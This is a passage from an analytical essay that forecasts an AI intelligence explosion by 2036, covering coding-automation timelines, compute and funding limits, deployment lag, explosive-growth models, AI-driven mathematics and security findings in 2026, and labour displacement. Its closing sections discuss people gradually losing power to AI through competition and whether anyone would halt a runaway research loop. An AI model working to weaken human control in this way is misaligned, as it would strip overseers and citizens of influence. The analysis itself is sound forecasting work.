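| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland's estimate of the chance of roughly this event by 2036 has risen from over 10 per cent in 2021 to 20 per cent in 2022 and more than 50 per cent in 2026.

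The medians give a false impression of precision. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland's median for the arrival of a superhuman programmer was 2027 under one method, with an 80 per cent interval from 2025 to 2039, and 2028 under another, with an interval that ran past 2050. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) then moved the median for fully automated coding three to five years later, mostly because of improvements to the model rather than new evidence. Since changes to the model can move the median by years, the exact year should not carry much weight.

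The group's later forecasts rely heavily on a simpler calculation. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and suppose that u − 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's estimates in mid-2026 were that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI once u reached 20. The time remaining is then:

5 × log<sub>2</sub>(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

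That points to the first half of 2028. If u was actually 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considered possible, the wait would be 44 months, so even a very large error in the starting value would delay the date by about two years. The assumption of steady doubling matters more. It would fail if AI improved quickly at writing code but slowly at the rest of programmers' work.

The AI Futures Project also extrapolated from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The methods' agreement is modest evidence, because the same forecasters chose the inputs and admit they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

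In its second-quarter update for 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. The scenario had correctly placed coding automation in early 2026, and had put the best Chinese models about six months behind, close to the seven months that one analysis found. It had wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and had greatly overestimated how much AI would preoccupy the public. Automated coding would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60 per cent.

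The forecasters assigned these grades themselves, but "AI 2027" has done well for such a detailed prediction. Its success so far covers only the years before an explosion, so it could still be wrong about what happens once coding agents run the research.

### Whether the chips will keep coming

Most of these forecasts assume that AI gets to full automation while compute is still growing quickly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* works out what happens if it isn't. Time horizons depend on training compute and on algorithms, and in this model the algorithms improve only through experiments, which also take compute. If both kinds of compute grow at the rate g, the growth rate of the time horizon is:

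γ(1 + λ/β)g

Here γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. The 1 represents bigger training runs, and λ/β represents better algorithms. If γ, λ and β are constant, halving g halves the growth of time horizons.

OpenAI's spending projections implied that its compute would start to grow more slowly around 2028. If so, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend suggested. Reaching 80 per cent reliability on those tasks would be delayed by seven years. The underlying relationship between compute and task length held fairly well across models of different sizes within two families, though it levelled off a little for the largest models.

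The calculation's dates are already outdated, because it started from a doubling time of seven months, which had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026. A month of work is about 167 hours, only 2.6 doublings above the 27 hours that the best public models had reached. Those doublings would take less than ten months at the recent rate and about nineteen at half that rate, so models would still reach month-long tasks by mid-2028. For tasks that take a working year, the same slowdown would postpone the date from late 2028 to the second half of 2030. These tasks have checkable answers, so completing them wouldn't amount to full automation, but the estimates suggest that a slowdown in compute would cause a delay of years rather than decades.

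Compute cannot keep growing at its recent pace until 2036 unless AI makes the world economy grow enormously, because there would not be enough money to pay for it. Suppose the AI industry spends $1 trillion a year and its compute grows 3.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's has. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year, spending has to grow about 2.7-fold a year. It would pass world output, roughly $120 trillion, in less than five years, well before 2036.

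A leading company can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of the new chips, but only for a while. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the compute coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Their combined share can therefore at most triple, which equals about ten months of growth at 3.7-fold a year.

Electricity supply and chip production could become limits sooner than money, since power plants and chip factories take years to build. Local votes against data centres are a weaker constraint, because developers refused by one county usually build elsewhere. Such votes would have to spread across many regions, or several countries, to delay growth in total data centre capacity by more than a few months.

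These limits make the next few years especially important. If AI research is still far from automated when compute growth slows, the remaining gaps will close more slowly, and the chance of an explosion in any given year will probably fall. But once research is automated, a software explosion needs no new chips, so a chip shortage that starts in 2031 would not stop an explosion that began in 2029.

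### Building a ten-year probability

An explosion by the end of 2036 requires that AI research be fully automated early enough, that the resulting feedback loop be strong enough, and that nobody stop it. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. How early automation must come depends on how fast the explosion builds. If progress takes 17 months to reach ten times its usual pace, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, automation must be complete by about the middle of 2035.

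The numbers below are illustrative. The last column shows how the sceptic's total changes if the sceptic adopts the believer's figure for that row alone.

| Step | Sceptic | Believer | Sceptic's total after adopting the believer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated in time | 50% | 90% | 14% |
| Loop strong enough, given automation | 20% | 60% | 24% |
| Nobody stops it, given both | 80% | 80% | 8% |
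| **Explosion by the end of 2036** | **8%** | **43%** | |

They disagree most about the strength of the loop. Both give automation at least a 50% chance, and the believer's greater confidence in it raises the overall probability of an explosion by less than a factor of two, while their disagreement about the loop changes that probability by a factor of three.

Published views fit this pattern. On automation, Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI carries out months-long research projects by mid-2028. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project puts the chance of automated coding by January 2035 at 80 per cent, after lowering a model's estimate of nearly 90. Full automation of research is harder. Someone with Erdil's median date of 2040 would go slightly below the sceptic's 50 per cent, but a very low figure is difficult to defend.

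The range for the loop is wider, and there is less evidence behind it. Part of the disagreement may also be about definitions. The believer and the sceptic could both accept Davidson and Houlden's model and still give probabilities of roughly 60% and 20%, if the believer defined an explosion as three years of progress in a single year and the sceptic required ten.

Hardly anyone has forecast the third step, which is whether governments and companies will let the process run. The AI Futures Project now gives dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as technically feasible, and Christiano likewise assumes no slowdown in his one-in-three estimate. Estimating what will actually happen requires multiplying such figures by the probability of the third step. Lowering that probability from 80 to 40 per cent would halve both totals, to 4 and 22 per cent.

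Multiplying three probabilities can also easily give an answer that is too low. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, software improves easily, and the chances of timely automation and a strong loop are 90 and 60 per cent. In the other, software is hard to improve, and the chances are 30 and 10 per cent. The averages are 60 and 35 per cent, and their product is 21 per cent. But the true chance of both is (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1) ÷ 2, or about 29 per cent, because software improves easily in most of the worlds that reach automation. The second number should therefore be the chance of a strong loop given that automation has already happened, which is about 48 per cent in this example.

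The three steps also leave out some routes to an explosion. Before full automation, AI might compress years of progress into months by doing most of the research, while people still made a few decisions and new chips kept arriving. This possibility raises both totals somewhat, with the largest effect in the next few years, while compute is still growing fast.

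## How quickly better AI would change the economy

An intelligence explosion could happen inside a few data centres, but it would change the rest of the economy only as other people began using the new systems. The deployment lag is the delay between a capability's arrival and its widespread use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that this lag will last decades. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, so they don't mean that the effects will be small.

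### From invention to reorganisation

The essay separates inventing AI methods, such as language models, from developing products that use them and from people deciding to adopt those products. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) adds a final stage, in which organisations rebuild their work around the technology. Narayanan expects this stage to be the slowest and thinks it has not really started, even in software engineering.

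The model for how quickly AI would change the economy is the electrification of factories. A steam-age factory ran all its machines from one large engine, through gears and belts. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric generator, which did not work well. The gains came when they realised that electricity could carry power to wherever a machine needed it, and laid out the factory around an assembly line. That took 40 years, partly because it also required new labour laws and new ways of hiring and training workers.

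AI takes longest to come into use where mistakes are dangerous. Prospect magazine reports that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied hospitals' attempts to predict conditions such as sepsis with AI, and that these attempts often failed in practice. Self-driving cars have taken far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

Benchmark scores don't measure reliability. An agent that scores 70 per cent may succeed every time at 70 per cent of the tasks, in which case a company can safely hand those over. Or it may fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, and then somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

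Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that the argument would hold even if AI systems improved themselves, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the systems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes more than the speed of AI progress will.

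### What the 2026 figures measure

A quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share was above 60 per cent. These figures weight every business equally, whatever its size, and count a firm that drafts the occasional email with a chatbot the same as one that has reorganised around AI, so they are evidence about little beyond the adoption stage.

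McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, comes closer to measuring the benefits. Only 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and the share had not risen. But large gains can fail to show up in profit. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut its costs by a tenth, competition may push prices down by as much, so that customers rather than shareholders benefit.

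The most informative of the three results concerns software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Coding is an intermediate step, a release is a finished product, and downloads measure demand for it.

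Narayanan and Kapoor have an explanation for such gaps. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they compare knowledge work to a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result. AI compresses the middle layer. In the keynote, Narayanan puts coding and debugging at perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. If that third goes 2.8 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, a project takes

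0.67 + 0.33 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.79

of the original time, so the same engineers finish about 27 per cent more projects. This is remarkably close to the 30 per cent that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found. The match is partly luck, because 180 per cent is the top of a range and more coding activity is not the same as faster coding. But it shows that the sandwich can explain a gap of this size without assuming that the extra code was worthless.

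### Why much better AI might spread faster

On the same assumptions, even instant coding would raise the number of finished projects by only 50 per cent, as long as AI can't do the other two-thirds of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor think that better models alone won't automate that work. This is convincing for accountability, because customers and courts want a person or a company to answer for a faulty product, however capable the model is. It is much less convincing for planning, testing and maintenance, which a more capable model could do. If AI took over the coding and half of the remaining work, the engineers could finish three times as many projects.

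The comparison with electricity is also weak because a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike an electric motor, could help redesign the workplace around itself by planning the new workflow, converting old records and training staff. New firms can also start without an old layout to replace. Narayanan replies that people who hoped AI agents would be "drop-in replacements" for workers are repeating the factory owners' mistake. Companies that rushed to automate with the agents of 2026 have run into costs and legal liabilities. Their experience is good evidence about agents that fail unpredictably, but weak evidence about how quickly companies could adopt reliable ones.

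Narayanan concedes some of this, describing the framework as correct unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement makes future effects look very different from past ones. The 2026 data therefore support a forecast that current AI will spread over many years. But we can't use them to estimate the lag for AI that could do a whole job, because no such AI was on the market.

### A century of progress in a decade

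*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) makes the best-known case for rapid change. It argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. If progress had been ten times as fast from 1925, the first moon landing would have come in mid-1929.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human research effort, about 4 per cent a year, with growth in the number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability. That number was growing 25-fold a year, because each year running the systems became about 10 times cheaper and the supply of chips for running them grew 2.5-fold. They describe this as growth more than 500 times as fast, based on annual increases of 2,400 per cent and 4 per cent. Measured in doublings, AI labour was still growing about 80 times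 as fast.

Once AI does as much research as people, total research effort should start to grow much faster. In the conservative scenario, training runs have stopped getting bigger by then and there is no software feedback loop. Algorithms still improve 2.5-fold a year and the chips for running AI double each year, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. This growth doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but it does require AI to match people at research in general, not just AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will likely reach that level within two decades and possibly within one.

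They calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. A simplified calculation gives a figure of similar size. If effort grows by 4 per cent a year, a century contains about 1,260 times as much research as the first year. Fitting that into ten years takes an average of 126 times the starting effort. If effort grows at a constant percentage rate, it must reach about 850 times its starting level by the end of the decade.

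This assumes that twice the effort always produces twice the progress. The table relaxes that assumption, using λ, the elasticity of progress with respect to effort. How quickly ideas get harder to find doesn't affect the answer, because the slow century and the fast decade make the same total progress.

| λ | Effect of doubling research effort on the pace | Increase in effort needed over the decade |
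|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% faster | 850-fold |
| 0.5 | 41% faster | 25,000-fold |
| 0.3 | 23% faster | 2.8-million-fold |
| 0.15 | 11% faster | 400-billion-fold |

The conservative scenario supplies enough effort in the first three rows but falls far short in the fourth. Davidson and Houlden's range for software research with a fixed number of chips was 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3. Laboratory sciences could plausibly have lower values. The argument therefore holds even if the estimated growth of AI labour is far off, but it fails if more thinking adds little without more equipment.

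### Experiments, materials and regulation

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this objection and raise the required increase in effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments and equipment. They don't derive the extra factor of ten from data, and the table suggests it could be far too small.

Their other replies are stronger. With so much research labour available, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. AI systems could also reuse old data and, in some fields, replace experiments with simulations. There is some evidence from AI research that AI can design useful experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that a model's choice of experiments saved computing time compared with the best human attempts. But those experiments gave quick feedback, unlike tests on patients.

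MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that overall progress is an average across fields. A century's worth of development could happen in a decade even if medicine stood still, as long as mathematics, computer science and computational biology moved fast enough. That average may be a fair measure of knowledge, but it is a poor measure of how people's lives change, because advances in mathematics can't replace a drug that a patient needs.

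Clinical trials, for example, would delay the medical benefits of better AI without permanently limiting them. Narayanan notes that trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. If AI started producing ten times as many promising drugs in 2030 and trials still took ten years, patients would get almost none of these drugs before 2040. After that, ten times as many could arrive each year, provided that hospitals and regulators had expanded their capacity to test them.

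The length of the delay is also partly a choice. Kapoor and colleagues take slow trials as their starting point and ask what prevents more testing by computer simulation and how regulators could rethink their procedures. Delays from specialised materials, another obstacle that Chan and colleagues list, are harder to shorten, because someone has to build a supply chain before anyone can use a new material at scale.

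These delays matter for a forecast that ends in 2036. Even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the decade after AI matches human researchers, much of that decade would fall after 2036 unless AI reaches that level very soon.

### Chips, factories and robots

AI could also end the equipment shortage by helping to build more equipment, through the chip-design and production loops. Existing factories can make some new chip designs, so better chips don't always require new factories. If AI-controlled robots could also mine materials and build power plants and factories, industry could keep expanding without more human workers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call an "industrial explosion". Machines have not caused one before because production always needed people too, and their number didn't grow along with the number of machines.

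A production loop could be very fast by economic standards and still be much slower than software progress. Suppose robots and factories could together build a complete copy of themselves in two years. Industrial capacity would then grow by 41 per cent a year, more than ten times as fast as the world economy normally does, and would be eight times as large after six years. At recent rates, software quality improves by about the same factor in two years.

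Getting started would also take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse say robots in 2025 were about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person at general-purpose tasks. Better AI should improve their control, and mass production should lower their cost. The price of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price has fallen about 27 per cent with each doubling of capacity. If robots followed the same curve, making them ten times cheaper would require production to grow about 150-fold. People would have to build the first factories, although AI could design the robots and direct the builders.

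Trammell and Korinek review economic models of AI that can do essentially all work. They find that automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. An AI company could therefore have an intelligence explosion without explosive growth in the wider economy, at least until machines could make more machines.

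### When linked loops produce explosive growth

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still contribute to an acceleration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of cumulative research effort on software improves it by 0.6 of a doubling, and that the same is true of chips. The amount of AI labour depends on software quality multiplied by chip power. If the chips stay fixed, r is 0.6 and progress slows. If AI does both kinds of research and better chips are put to use immediately, each doubling of cumulative effort on both yields 1.2 doublings of AI labour, and progress accelerates.

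*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to many research sectors that improve one another's tools. It adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

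In growth models, "singularity" usually means that a quantity becomes infinite in finite time, so the result is best understood as growth that speeds up until something outside the model stops it. The other sectors need surprisingly little automation for this to happen. However, the result starts from full automation of software research, which forecasters disagree about. If that happened in 2030, a six-year delay would end in 2036. Ord's point about generation times also matters more here than it does for software, because one production loop can take years.

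Economists have an older reason to doubt explosive growth. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back the whole economy, and Charles Jones repeated the argument in 2026. When machines make some goods almost free, people spend most of their money on whatever is still scarce, because the cheap goods can't replace everything else.

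The table illustrates this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, chosen for simplicity. In this example, AI does a share of the economy's tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, and people do the rest. In the last column, workers can move from the automated tasks to the others.

| Share of tasks AI does | Highest possible output if workers stay put | If workers move |
|---|---|---|
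| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

An industry that accounts for 2 per cent of the economy can't transform it, however productive AI makes that industry. But the limit on growth rises steeply as AI takes over more tasks. For the economy to grow tenfold in a decade, AI would have to do about two-thirds of all tasks at almost no cost, even if every displaced worker moved smoothly into the remaining third.

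Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The two sides therefore agree on much of the mathematics and differ over how quickly AI will take over the tasks that are hardest to automate. Many of those tasks are physical or involve responsibility for other people's safety, and the deployment lag is longest for such work. So explosive growth of the whole economy by 2036 looks much less likely than an intelligence explosion by then.

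### Where the lag doesn't apply

AI companies can use a new model as soon as it exists, because they don't have to win over a customer and they already know how the model works. Anthropic reported that the share of research AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months. Most American businesses were not using AI at all during that time.

Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would therefore do little to stop a software intelligence explosion, unless AI research itself needs experience from the outside world. According to *Lab vs. Life*, *AI as Normal Technology* holds that each round of AI progress has to wait until the previous round is in wide use. *Lab vs. Life* also reports the counterargument that an AI extremely good at coding might gain general skills that carry over to other areas without much outside feedback. Waiting for wide deployment seems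 unnecessary for improvements to algorithms, which companies can test on their own chips, but some waiting is probably unavoidable for AI that has to practise medicine or run a building site.

Slow adoption can still delay an explosion, because companies that earn less from AI can buy fewer chips in the years before AI research is fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect as a loop in which economic output finances more chips and data. Once a company has automated its research, its AI can keep improving itself for a time on the chips the company already owns.

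Attackers also avoid most of the lag. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, explain that their argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion. Their argument about misuse can't, because an attacker doesn't need an organisation to adopt AI before doing harm, so they rely on better defences instead. A hospital might need years to introduce an AI system safely, while a criminal could use the same model against the hospital's computers within days of getting it.

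## What would make the transition disorderly

A transition becomes disorderly when AI changes faster than people and institutions can respond. A regulator might need two years to write a rule. In that time, AI time horizons would grow about elevenfold at the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, and about a hundredfold at the late-2026 rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. At the faster rate, a rule designed for AI that does hour-long tasks would take effect when AI could do hundred-hour tasks.

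Slow institutions are only one source of disorder. Harms can spread faster than remedies, as when a computer worm copies itself while technicians repair machines one by one. Abilities can arrive in a bad order, for example if AI becomes useful to makers of biological weapons before developers have good safeguards against misuse, a case that Chan and colleagues mention. Adjustment can also be harder when it happens fast, because people who might have retired or retrained over ten years lose their jobs within two.

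### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the mismatch with a thought experiment in which the century after 1925 takes ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

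The danger in a tenfold speedup of invention comes from whatever doesn't speed up with it, such as human thought. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course, but sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to an ordinary century of invention in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The missile crisis is a slightly misleading example, because faster invention would more likely give leaders many more hard decisions in the same term of office than make a crisis shorter. If forty years of invention had arrived in four, a president who served from 1925 to 1929 would have had to deal with inventions from penicillin and radar to the hydrogen bomb and the communications satellite. Congress would still have faced elections every two years, and courts would still have taken years over a single case.

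### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have already experienced something like this. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and the next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

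The Navier–Stokes result set off a dispute over credit, reported in Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up a method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says its model could not have learned anything from the prompts Buckmaster had typed into OpenAI's coding tool over the previous two months. Mathematicians usually settle such disputes by comparing dates and correspondence, which is harder when one party runs the software the other was using. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling the episode a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a reference to the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

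People also disagree about who can be an author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves credit for humans. But Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company and that Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

Mathematicians responded to the Navier–Stokes announcement within days. On 11 September, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' highest prize, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that a solution was only ever a sign of progress towards the real goal, human understanding. Solving a famous problem used to mean that people had developed new methods, which they then simplified and taught to students.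 A company that rushes to announce an answer leaves that work undone. The abilities arrived in an awkward order, since AI could produce proofs before anyone had a good way to absorb them.

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees, predicting that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He points out that mathematicians already accept some proofs that run to thousands of pages and are too much for any one person to absorb. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for a new and compelling explanation, much as universities have for a new proof. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, finds the tone of the community's responses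 generally positive, although everyone expects their daily work to change.

On 21 September, nine prominent researchers announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026). Its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of new results. The members are unpaid and independent of the company, but they have no power over what it does. OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts fifteen days after the announcement.

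These reactions were very fast by academic standards, and Tao regretted that the medallists had no time for the kind of consultation that preceded the Leiden Declaration.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theoretical computer science conference, received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its organisers say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They limited each author to five submissions and made the submissions public with the authors' names. STOC also requires all authors to be human and asks for a 20- to 30-minute video explaining each paper.

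STOC's organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. Even with the rules, STOC listed 1,665. If each paper needs three reviews, the 99-person committee has to obtain about 50 reviews per member, up from 24 before. The videos alone would take at least 550 hours to watch. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers, or to one if the author has never published at a major AI conference.

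Mathematics shows that a community can start to adapt within weeks, but it is an unusually easy case. A wrong proof injures nobody, computers can check many of the new proofs, and the experts affected mostly know how to reach one another. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the mathematicians see their field as a test case for other professions, but it may be a poor guide to those in which a mistake can kill someone. The response is also unfinished. STOC's organisers call their rules experiments and won't know how well they worked until after the conference in June 2027.

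### Software flaws and repairs

In software security, unlike in mathematics, attackers try to use each discovery to cause harm. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

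The steady share implies that the number of exploited flaws has doubled. At 1.4 per cent, 100,000 flaws would include 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than about 700 the year before. If AI were mainly finding obscure flaws that no attacker would bother with, the share should have fallen. But there is no sign yet that attackers have used AI to exploit a much larger proportion of the flaws they could find, though they may not have got round to the newest ones.

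Repair of software flaws has sped up in some places but fallen far behind discovery in others. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any full year before. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found by its AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites a count by VulnCheck of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the people who maintain the software, a repair rate of about 4 per cent. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without updating the ledger, but many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who can't hire staff to handle the extra reports.

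Chan and colleagues suggest that in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, AI-driven attack and defence could keep pace with each other, though human procedures may still slow defenders down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers need 100 days to discover a flaw, the software company needs 30 days to repair it, and a hospital needs another 60 to test and install the repair. The hospital is safe on day 90, ten days before the attackers are ready. If AI then makes both the discovery and the repair ten times as fast, the attackers are ready on day 10 and the repair on day 3, but the hospital still needs 60 days to test and install it. The hospital isn't safe until day 63, which leaves it exposed for 53 days.

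The 2026 figures are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. They count flaws and repairs rather than damage, so they can't show whether the world's computers became less safe. Repairing a flaw removes it for good, so software could be much safer after a bad year than before it, if the repairs catch up.

### Biology and jobs

The delay is longer when the remedy is physical. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those few days out of eleven months. Trials, manufacturing and approval took the rest. AI could shorten some of these steps, but probably not as much as it could shorten the design of a dangerous virus.

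The best defences against such a mismatch therefore work before anyone knows what the threat is. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiles of protective equipment, systems that detect new pathogens, and a type of ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air. These take time to build, but the work can start before a particular virus appears.

Faster change is harder to adjust to, partly because fewer jobs can be cut through retirements and voluntary departures. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people and will soon need only 60,000. Employers hire nobody, and 4 per cent of the workers retire or quit each year. If the change takes ten years, about 33,500 people retire or quit and 6,500 lose their jobs. If it takes two years, only about 8,000 retire or quit and 32,000 lose their jobs, about five times as many.

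The usual comparison is the China Shock, the surge in American imports from China that began in the 1990s and accelerated after 2001. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016) that the surge eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011. That is at most about 200,000 a year, while US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people a year. But the losses fell heavily on towns that depended on a few industries such as furniture and textiles. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in *The China Shock* (2016) that wages and workforce participation stayed low in the affected areas for at least a decade.

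So even a fairly small loss of jobs, spread over more than ten years, can do lasting damage if it is concentrated. AI might spread its losses over more places, because office work is less tied to particular towns than furniture-making is. However, it could take over the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into, which Chinese factories mostly could not do. People may also adjust too early. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that firms and workers have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to acquire it. If AI then acquires the skill later than expected, too few people will have it.

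### Whether slower is tidier

All of this seems to favour a slow transition, though people who predict a "slow" one often mean something quite dramatic. Paul Christiano predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave about a one-third chance to a fast "takeoff" (the usual word for the passage to AI far beyond human ability).

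Christiano's gradual scenario includes the world economy doubling in four years, which means growing by 19 per cent a year instead of the usual 3 or so. That would be the fastest sustained growth in history. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the word "slow" because the scenario is gradual only in the sense that it has no sudden jumps. A gradual transition could even finish sooner than an abrupt one, because useful AI would already be speeding up development along the way. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but dangerously steep. In the forecast it describes, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

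A transition that took decades might still end badly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed. They could still vote and choose what to buy, but the AI's owners would have more money to spend on influencing laws and public opinion.

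People could lose power to AI through competition, without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from an absolute one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. The relative loss could be hard to notice. If people's total income grew by 2 per cent a year while the economy grew by 10 per cent, after thirty years they would be 80 per cent richer, but their share of the economy would have fallen from 60 per cent to about 6.

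States that depend on oil revenue provide some evidence for this argument. Their governments often need little from their citizens and give them little say. But Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a government no longer depends on taxpayers, although Norway still needs its people to run almost everything else. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weakness in such scenarios, their assumption that technological progress will be uninterrupted. People who were losing their incomes and influence would have reasons to interrupt it, and for some years they would still have the votes to do so.

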